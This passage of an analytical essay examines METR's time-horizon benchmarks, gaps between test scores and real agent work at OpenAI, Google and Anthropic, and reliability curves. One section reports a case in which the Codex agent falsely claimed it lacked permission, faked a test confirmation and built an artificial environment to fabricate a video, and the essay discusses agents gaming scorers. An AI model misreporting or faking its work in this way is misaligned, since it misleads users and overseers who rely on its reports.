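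Some of the acceleration may also come from combining two kinds of tasks. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that roughly the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions, while most of the others require a series of steps. Small improvements have a larger effect on tasks with many steps. If an agent's success rate on a single step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of getting 20 steps right rises from 36% to 67%. Models began to complete many of the longer tasks in 2024, just when METR's trend became steeper, so steady improvement could have produced the bend. Epoch AI's index became steeper in the same year, but Lewis thinks this may also reflect a change in the mix of tasks, because many new reasoning tests entered the index just as reasoning models appeared. This explanation wouldn't make the recent doubling time wrong as a description of progress on long tasks,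 since the best models have been working on those since 2024.

Another of Witkin's objections, that models may have memorised answers, has already failed a test. He estimated that up to two-thirds of the tasks in METR's main set were at risk of appearing in models' training data. When Barry removed the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the current suite, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose lead came almost entirely from a few public optimisation tasks. However, it also does well on optimisation elsewhere, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

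METR often points to similar exponential trends on other benchmarks. Witkin replies, in a comment published by Transformer, the newsletter that ran his article, that those benchmarks share many of the faults of METR's own. Annotators guessed many of the human times, and AI companies train their models heavily for the tests. He is right that these trends are not independent confirmation. However, the shared faults would have to get steadily worse to create exponential growth where there was none.

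The past growth rate is also an uncertain guide to the future. Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data, and they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, where changing one assumption about how quickly successive doublings get easier moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

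### Whether hours are a measure of capability

Lewis argues that even if all the human times were perfect, a doubling of the horizon would not mean any fixed amount of improvement. To say how much better one model is than another, he says, researchers need a scale with equal steps, such as Celsius, where one degree always means the same increase in temperature. Exam marks aren't such a scale, because someone who scores six out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four, even if the marks correctly show who is better.

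He finds that a model's time horizon grows close to exponentially with the share of METR's tasks it completes, roughly doubling with each additional 6 percentage points. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and like exponential growth when plotted as hours. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison supports him, because their ability scores match the logarithm of METR's horizons and so rise roughly linearly while the horizons rise exponentially.

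Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because of how human time relates to difficulty. Studies of test-taking find that the time a person takes to answer a question grows exponentially as the question gets harder for them. If so, a model that improves by equal steps will pass tasks whose human times keep doubling. Lewis finds it strange to treat minutes as a direct measure of capability. METR's 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which by that measure would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

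Kwa had already given up the claim that Lewis attacks when he wrote his note, seven months before Lewis's essay. He presents the time horizon as a way to turn test results into an intuitive comparison with people. He warns that doubling it doesn't double the share of work that can be automated, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. He does defend the rate at which horizons grow on software and research tasks, and the date by which that rate implies agents will be able to do month-long ones.

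Lewis's argument doesn't refute that defence. A company deciding whether to give an agent a two-day programming job needs to know how often agents finish such jobs, not how capable they are in general. The horizon addresses that question directly, within the errors of the human times. The defence doesn't extend to people who cite the chart as proof that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent.

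The direction of progress is much more certain than the hours or the doubling time, because it doesn't depend on human times. Newer models complete tasks in METR's suite that older ones failed. Lewis accepts that test scores can usually show which of two models is better. The exact horizon, which headlines quote most often, is the least certain of METR's results. For the best models, a sensible minimum allowance for error is a factor of two in either direction.

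## Whether success in tests carries over to real work

On METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour time horizon, the longest METR has reported for a public model, should complete about 88% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. At OpenAI in October 2026, researchers gave agents tasks of that length, and the agents completed 46% of them without human help. Part of this gap comes from how the two organisations choose tasks and count successes, and the rest comes from a real difference between passing a test and doing a job.

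### What tests leave out

Test tasks come with full instructions, because an automatic scorer needs one definition of success. People at work leave a lot unsaid. If the owner of the Berlin shop asks for "sales by day", she might mean the day of the order, the payment or the delivery, and an employee would know which. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on the company's experience of selling Devin, a coding agent. It reports that models struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes, so people still have to step in.

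Real tasks also involve systems that other people rely on. Changing how the shop stores its order times might fix the sales report but break the delivery company's software, which reads the same database. A test on an isolated copy would miss this. However, agents can be most useful when working on an existing system. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), staff describe agents as excellent at troubleshooting the company's own research infrastructure. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them.

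Some requests can't succeed at all. A researcher may ask for an experiment on data that a colleague has deleted, or for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. Test designers try to exclude such tasks, with mixed results. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced that the company would stop using the benchmark, a widely used set of programming problems. Some of its tests were so narrow that they could reject a correct repair, and others checked for things the instructions hadn't mentioned. Material from the benchmark had also leaked into models' training data. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but by July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set were broken too.

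Of these faults, narrow tests make agents look worse than they are, and leaked answers make them look better. If nobody could honestly pass the broken 30% of tasks, a score above 70% would be evidence of memory or luck. Agents may therefore do better or worse at real work than their public benchmark scores suggest.

Agents can also satisfy a scorer without doing the work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, danluu describes asking OpenAI's agent Codex in 2025 to find the change that had caused a fault in a program's user interface. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. danluu asked for a video made in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. danluu discovered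 only by repeating the steps by hand that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to imitate the fault. The next change Codex named was the right one, and danluu still thought the exercise had saved a lot of time.

An automatic scorer that required only a test and a video would have passed the faked result. Because METR reviews suspicious runs, gaming probably explains little of the gap between its results and agents' performance in ordinary work. Gaming matters more where no one reviews the runs. If an agent solves 60% of its tasks and fakes a pass on 10% of the rest, its score rises only to 64%, but one in 16 of its apparent successes is false.

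### Code that maintainers would accept

Working code can still be unacceptable. It may duplicate something the project already has, lack tests of its own, or be too tangled for the next programmer to change safely. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the shared code, are best placed to judge.

In research METR published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed agents' code fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may well be lower now. It also depends partly on how the review was done, since agents that received the reviewer's comments could often have fixed the problem, as a new employee would.

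Cognition has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark, FrontierCode, by having open-source maintainers write the criteria for each task. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. The second version, from October 2026, has stricter criteria and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change an average of 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

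| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

These six models score within eight points of one another on version 1.1, but their scores span nearly 22 points on version 2.0. Results on the smaller tasks therefore didn't show how much the models differ on bigger ones. A company that chose among them using the older scores would have had little reason to expect such large differences.

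Because solutions can earn partial marks, a score of 45.5% could mean that 57% of them passed the blocking criteria and earned four-fifths of the marks on average. The score is therefore not the share of the model's work that maintainers would merge. Cognition also benefits commercially if people believe that coding agents still need a good product around them. But the scores show that the best models of autumn 2026 fall well short of full marks when experienced maintainers set the standard.

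### Tests built from paid work

Outside software, the most demanding test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It uses whole freelance projects, such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analyses and web applications. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. That is an average of at least 25 hours per project. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

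An agent has to carry out each project from start to finish, and human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. This standard is meant to match what a paying client would accept, so work that is nearly good enough counts as a failure.

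In October 2025, the *Remote Labor Index* paper described agents as "near the floor", with a best score of 2.5%. By July 2026, the best score was 16.1% (Import AI, 2026).

| Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

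A sixfold increase in nine months is fast, but the sample is small. With 39 successes in 240 projects, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21% from chance alone. The results also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

The difficulty of real work compared with tests does not explain the whole difference between 16% and METR's results. Many of the projects depend on looking at images or using design software, and Kwa found models much weaker at operating a computer by sight than at programming. An agent that draws a poor floor plan for a real project may draw an equally poor one in a test.

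In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of digital work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But the tasks are fairly self-contained and better defined than most jobs, so Brand and Burnham warn that a high score wouldn't mean an agent could take over a whole profession. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, explain why it won't fit on the site and revise the plan after the first meeting.

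Shorter tasks show steadier progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text tasks drawn from the US government's catalogue of occupations. The researchers found little sign of AI suddenly mastering narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that it mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once. This is a reason to doubt that AI will keep improving on tests without ever becoming able to do some kinds of real work. However, the study covers only tasks that a language model could do in text, which excludes much of what the Remote Labor Index measures.

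### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

All these tests use tasks that someone chose in advance. OpenAI instead examined what happened to the work that its own research staff gave to agents. It described its method in September 2026 and published new figures on 18 November in a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026).

For the September report, OpenAI analysed coding-agent sessions from members of its research organisation, which includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure as well as scientists. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

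No one timed people on these tasks, so the human times are rougher than METR's. Leaving out the uncertain cases could matter even more. If a classifier can judge only 70 of 100 tasks and rates 46% of those as successes, the success rate over all 100 could be anything from 32% to 62%. The classifier may also accept work that a careful reader would reject, and it could count a faked result like the one from Codex as a success.

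EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison.

| Estimated human time | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | Completed without human intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in the shorter band and rose by a factor of 2.7 in the longer one. It also varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests for code that runs finished models for users. Watching a training run mostly means reading figures and recognising known faults. Code of the second kind has to fit a large system that is already in use, so one would expect unstated requirements to cause the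 most failures there.

Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, a change in what people delegate can look like a change in the agents. If a team delegated only these two kinds, and monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of its requests, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign. It reported in September that the use of agents for monitoring had grown notably since January, though this doesn't show how much of the monitoring was in the two bands.

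The opposite effect is just as plausible. People may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use Codex inside and outside OpenAI, found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Longer requests alone don't lower the success rate in OpenAI's bands, because a ten-hour task falls outside both. The rate falls only if people also delegate harder or less clearly described tasks of the same length as before. That probably happens, but no one has measured how often.

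The bands count only unassisted successes, and agents did considerably better with help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If that proportion still held in October, agents would have succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks with or without help, twice the unassisted figure. This is only an indication, because the method changed, but it helps to reconcile the low rates with OpenAI's announcement that it now has an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

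The lack of an intervention also doesn't show that an agent needed no help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone running four agents can't follow each one closely, so some tasks will have had no intervention because nobody was watching.

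Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output produced in bulk. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. Although the question was hypothetical, the result suggests that an agent that fails at half its longer tasks can be extremely useful to an expert who recognises the failures.

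### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind released internal figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Agents made the other 12% or so on their own.

The 12% figure measures how much autonomy agents had at Google, not how often they succeeded. It sets only a lower limit on how much they could have handled, because some of the steering may have been company policy or habit, on changes that the agent could have finished alone. Steering can also be a single sentence about which of two designs the team prefers, and a code change can be one line or a thousand.

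Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude "led". According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings of its work, which might be too high. Nobody can rank the three companies' agents by these numbers, because 46% is a share of delegated tasks, 88% is a share of code changes, and 26% is a share of all the work, including work that nobody delegated.

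### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the boom in solar power, thinks internal data from OpenAI and Google discredit the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares the 80% time horizons that benchmarks imply with those he derived from the two companies' data. Naam, who had already taken a sceptical view of self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to grade them, and so miss the messiness of real work.

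| 80% horizon taken from | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark scores of the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

On Naam's figures, agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and agents inside Google only on tasks that take about 9 minutes. These internal horizons are 26.7 hours divided by 133 and by 177.

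The benchmark side of the comparison starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which isn't measured in hours. To turn an index score C into a time horizon H, one needs models for which both are known and a line through them,

log₂ H = u + v·C

where u and v are the numbers that fit best. The line then supplies a horizon for models that METR hasn't measured. It assumes that the link between the two scales stays the same as models improve, which is risky for the newest ones. An error of one doubling in H would change the ratio of 33 to about 16 or 66. Eliminating it would take an error of five doublings.

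In METR's own results, which don't depend on the conversion, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80%. That is 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 36 times his figure for Google, so his ratios of 33 and 41 are reasonable. His larger ratios of 133 and 177 look roughly five times too high if the 26.7 hours is meant as an 80% horizon like the others, because METR found about that length at 50% success for the best public models in November.

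OpenAI's two bands of task length also allow a check on the internal side. The horizons below come from taking the geometric mean of each band's limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as its typical task length, then fitting a METR-style curve to the success rates.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

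The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure fits the data. But the gap between METR's horizon and OpenAI's internal one depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's internal horizon, rather than roughly 30 times.

The choice matters even more for measuring the speed of progress. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two bands support this finding, since they imply an increase of only about a third in seven months. In the same data, however, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months METR reported in 2025. Agents got much better at longer tasks, but the length of task they can complete four times out of five hardly increased.

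The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more. If October's success rate in the longer band were 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would barely change, but the 80% horizon would rise to 28 minutes. METR's 80% horizons have a similar weakness. If they are ten times too long, as Moss argues, the ratio would fall from 33 to about three.

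Impossible tasks can distort an 80% horizon even more. If a share m of requests can't succeed whatever the agent does, the observed success rate is

(1 − m) × p(t)

where p(t) is the agent's chance on a feasible task that takes a person time t. An agent then has to succeed on more than 80% of the feasible tasks to reach 80% overall. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon and the usual slope of 0.6, the effect is drastic.

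| Share of requests that can't succeed | Observed 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 5 hours 27 minutes |
| 10% | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| 15% | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 19% | 10 minutes |
| 20% or more | None at any length |

With 19% of requests impossible, an agent exactly as good as METR's tests imply would show the ten-minute 80% horizon that Naam finds. This is a serious objection to comparing 80% horizons, and one of three that Naam answers in an addendum. But impossible requests don't explain the whole gap between the tests and real work, because the same agent would still complete 71% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and OpenAI's agents completed 46%.

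Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could affect the comparison with the best models on 1 September, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's data with its own models. He also objects that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't test the suggestion. The remaining objection, that the index is the wrong measure, is much weaker because METR's direct measurements lead to similar ratios.

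### How much each explanation can account for

Success rates are better than time horizons for dividing the gap among its possible explanations, because the curves are so shallow that a moderate difference in success rate becomes a very large difference in hours. METR's curve predicts 88% success on tasks of two to four hours, while OpenAI observed 46%, a gap of 42 percentage points. The table shows how far each explanation alone would lower the prediction, assuming that OpenAI's agents were as good as the best public models.

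| Explanation | Assumption | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon is too long | It should be 13.5 hours | 79% |
| Some requests can't succeed | One in ten | 79% |
| Some requests can't succeed | One in five | 70% |
| Agents need help to finish | Half of the successes involve an intervention | 44% |
| The work isn't good enough | Reviewers reject half of what passes tests | 44% |

Halving METR's horizon and treating one request in ten as impossible would together lower the prediction to about 71%. These allowances are generous but believable, and they account for 17 points of the 42-point gap. Classifier errors and changes in what people delegate could each move the total either way. The changes in delegation affect both the trend since March and the level in October.

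The other 25 points would be explained if a person had to step in, or would reject the result, in about one of every three runs that would pass a test. That rate is plausible, because more than half of the successful longer tasks in OpenAI's September data involved an intervention, and maintainers turned down about half of the earlier agents' passing repairs. Researchers often step in because the work isn't good enough, so adding the effects of interventions and rejections would count many of the same runs twice.

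The professionals whom METR hired also failed often, completing only about half of their attempts at tasks of a minute or more. Compared with that, 46% might look respectable, but it is low for someone who wants to hand over a task and not think about it again. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its researchers finish comparable work without asking a colleague.

The missing points mean different things for autonomy depending on why people intervened. If researchers mostly supplied facts they had left out of their requests, today's agents could close much of the gap with better instructions, but if researchers mostly corrected bad decisions, the agents themselves have to improve. OpenAI's 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code suggest that the reasons vary by type of work, so a company would learn more from recording why people intervene in its own tasks than from any overall average.

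## Whether dependability comes with capability

METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, so dependability would follow capability after a delay. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton treat reliability as independent of capability. In their view, a very capable agent can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work. A company that needs a dependable agent can wait for better models if METR is right, but if the Princeton researchers are right, developers will have to measure and improve reliability separately.

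### How mistakes add up over a long task

In the simplest model of a long task, one mistake at any step ruins the whole. If an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, independently each time, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)^n

| Steps the agent gets right | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
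| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Reducing mistakes tenfold lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

Real agents also notice some of their mistakes and repair them. If an agent repairs a share r, its chance of finishing becomes

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes leaves a mistake behind on one step in 1,000, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs nothing. Recovery matters more than per-step accuracy on long tasks because some mistakes become almost inevitable. Over 1,000 steps, the 99% agent will make about ten mistakes, and it must repair them all to finish.

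*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that newer models adapt better to mistakes, which is some early evidence that recovery improves with capability. For the paper, METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a later model. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

The agent got no such feedback about the daylight-saving error in the Berlin shop's report. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and 30% of its mistakes produce no feedback. If it repairs all the others, it will finish 74% of 100-step tasks but only 5% of 1,000-step ones.

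### What a 50% horizon implies about higher success rates

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

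p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting one day's work right has only a 25% chance of getting two days' work right.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that an extra nine would take about two more years if horizons doubled every seven months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about one year.

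In 2025 he judged that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, better for some models and worse for others, though he did no formal test. He has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepts a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

p(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant. A value below 1 means the rate appears to fall as tasks get longer. The best estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and mostly about 0.6. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

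| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve (b = 0.6) | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 47 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | less than a second |

The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and both fit better than a constant rate. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve predicted results better than METR's logistic curve, so the logistic curve isn't exactly right either.

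The curves agree closely near 50%, where the data are plentiful, and diverge at the extremes. Ord reports that on METR's data, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The gap depends on the values of b and k, which is why it is smaller in the table. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

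More data of the same kind would not settle the matter quickly. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing no more than once in 100 independent runs, which would make it look like a 99% agent. In 2025, METR had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so any figure for a 99% horizon comes mostly from the formula its author chose.

### Whether agents get safer as a task goes on

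Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that time-horizon curves can't establish whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. A falling rate would be good news for people who want agents to work alone, because an agent that had got through the first few hours of a project would be less likely to fail in the next few.

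But each task in METR's suite has only one length. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half of its tasks are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent would complete 42% of 10-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour tasks. The second ten hours would seem to add much less risk than the first, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. This is because the agent would have failed nearly all the hard tasks by the tenth hour, leaving the easy ones to supply the remaining successes. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

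Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, he found no evidence that failure rates decline within a task. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, the rate seemed to rise. This result assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, an assumption that METR's data generally can't test.

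Zhao tested a version of that assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, though these added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Qwen3-8B.

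When he gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short chains. These were small models doing sums without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different in the best agents. But the experiment shows that a step can become harder just because it belongs to a longer task, which simple compounding leaves out. It also suggests that dividing a long task at points where someone can verify the result so far could help.

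### Repeated runs on tasks of different lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested agents on real tool use. They wrote 396 tasks of four lengths, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. The table shows success rates with the simpler scaffold.

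| Human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 9.1% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 22.2% | 2.0% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 34.3% | 8.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, and give Qwen3 30B as an example. But the reliability of the strongest models they tested fell more slowly than predicted. The longest tasks take people at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so at a constant failure rate, DeepSeek V3's success rate would have fallen from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 17% or less on the longest. It fell to 79.8%.

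Part of the explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, the average for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for documents fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

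The study also measured how much success varied from task to task. For the four strongest models, this variance was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on tasks of more than 30 minutes as on shorter ones. For the weakest model, it was only 0.26 times as high, because that model failed almost all the long tasks. The researchers call high variance on long tasks a sign of capability and advise companies to prefer models that show it.

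This advice is doubtful, because the ratio mostly restates the success rates. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. The usual variance formula, p × (1 − p), gives a ratio of 2.4 from these rates alone, close to the reported 2.6. A model that never failed a long task would have a ratio of zero.

Surprisingly, two of the best models broke down most often. The researchers' software detected a "meltdown", meaning a change from orderly work to incoherent behaviour, in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. None of the other eight models exceeded 4%. Khanal and colleagues think stronger models try more ambitious plans, which sometimes end in a meltdown, while weaker ones follow simple routines that rarely finish a long task.

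The explanation is reasonable, but the detector gives it little support. It raises an alarm when the entropy of an agent's last few actions exceeds 1.711 bits. Entropy here measures how evenly the actions are spread over different tools. Three tools used equally often give 1.585 bits, so the alarm goes off only if the agent uses at least four different tools in quick succession. An agent that searches the web, reads a file, writes a new one and runs a test could set it off while working well, but an agent stuck repeating the same call would not.

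Added memory didn't help any of the models. The second scaffold let an agent save notes and put them all back into its instructions at every step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, six models scored lower with this scaffold, by up to 0.14 in partial credit, and the other four scored about the same. The researchers blame the steps agents spent writing notes and the space the notes took up in the text the model had to read. They tested only this basic kind of memory, so a scaffold that selects which notes to show might do better.

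They recommend dividing long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks to its short-task rate of 92.9%. Division alone wouldn't achieve that, because an agent with a 92.9% chance of getting each piece right would have only a 17% chance of getting all 24 pieces of a task right. The benefit comes from checking each piece and retrying the ones that fail. If the check catches every failure and a single retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the agent would get 99.5% of the pieces right and finish 89% of the tasks. But retrying doesn't help with a piece that the agent fails every time.

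### Whether better models have become more dependable

METR's trends are the best evidence that capability and dependability improve together. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 raised both by about a quarter, taking the best 50% horizon from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes and the best 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25.

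METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so the two trends aren't independent. There are also exceptions. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. The 80% horizon that Naam calculated for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied.

Even if all horizons double at the same rate, the wait for dependable agents could be long. On the logistic curve, the 99% horizon would take 28 months to reach today's 50% horizon. It would take about 22 months under a constant failure rate and about 37 months on the Weibull curve.

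One objection to the Princeton view is that a capable enough agent would also be reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that unsupervised, high-stakes work requires at least 99.9% success, which they doubt today's kind of agent will reach. This reply is persuasive for today's agents, but it implies that capability and reliability converge as success rates approach 100%, so the disagreement is largely about how soon agents will reach that level.

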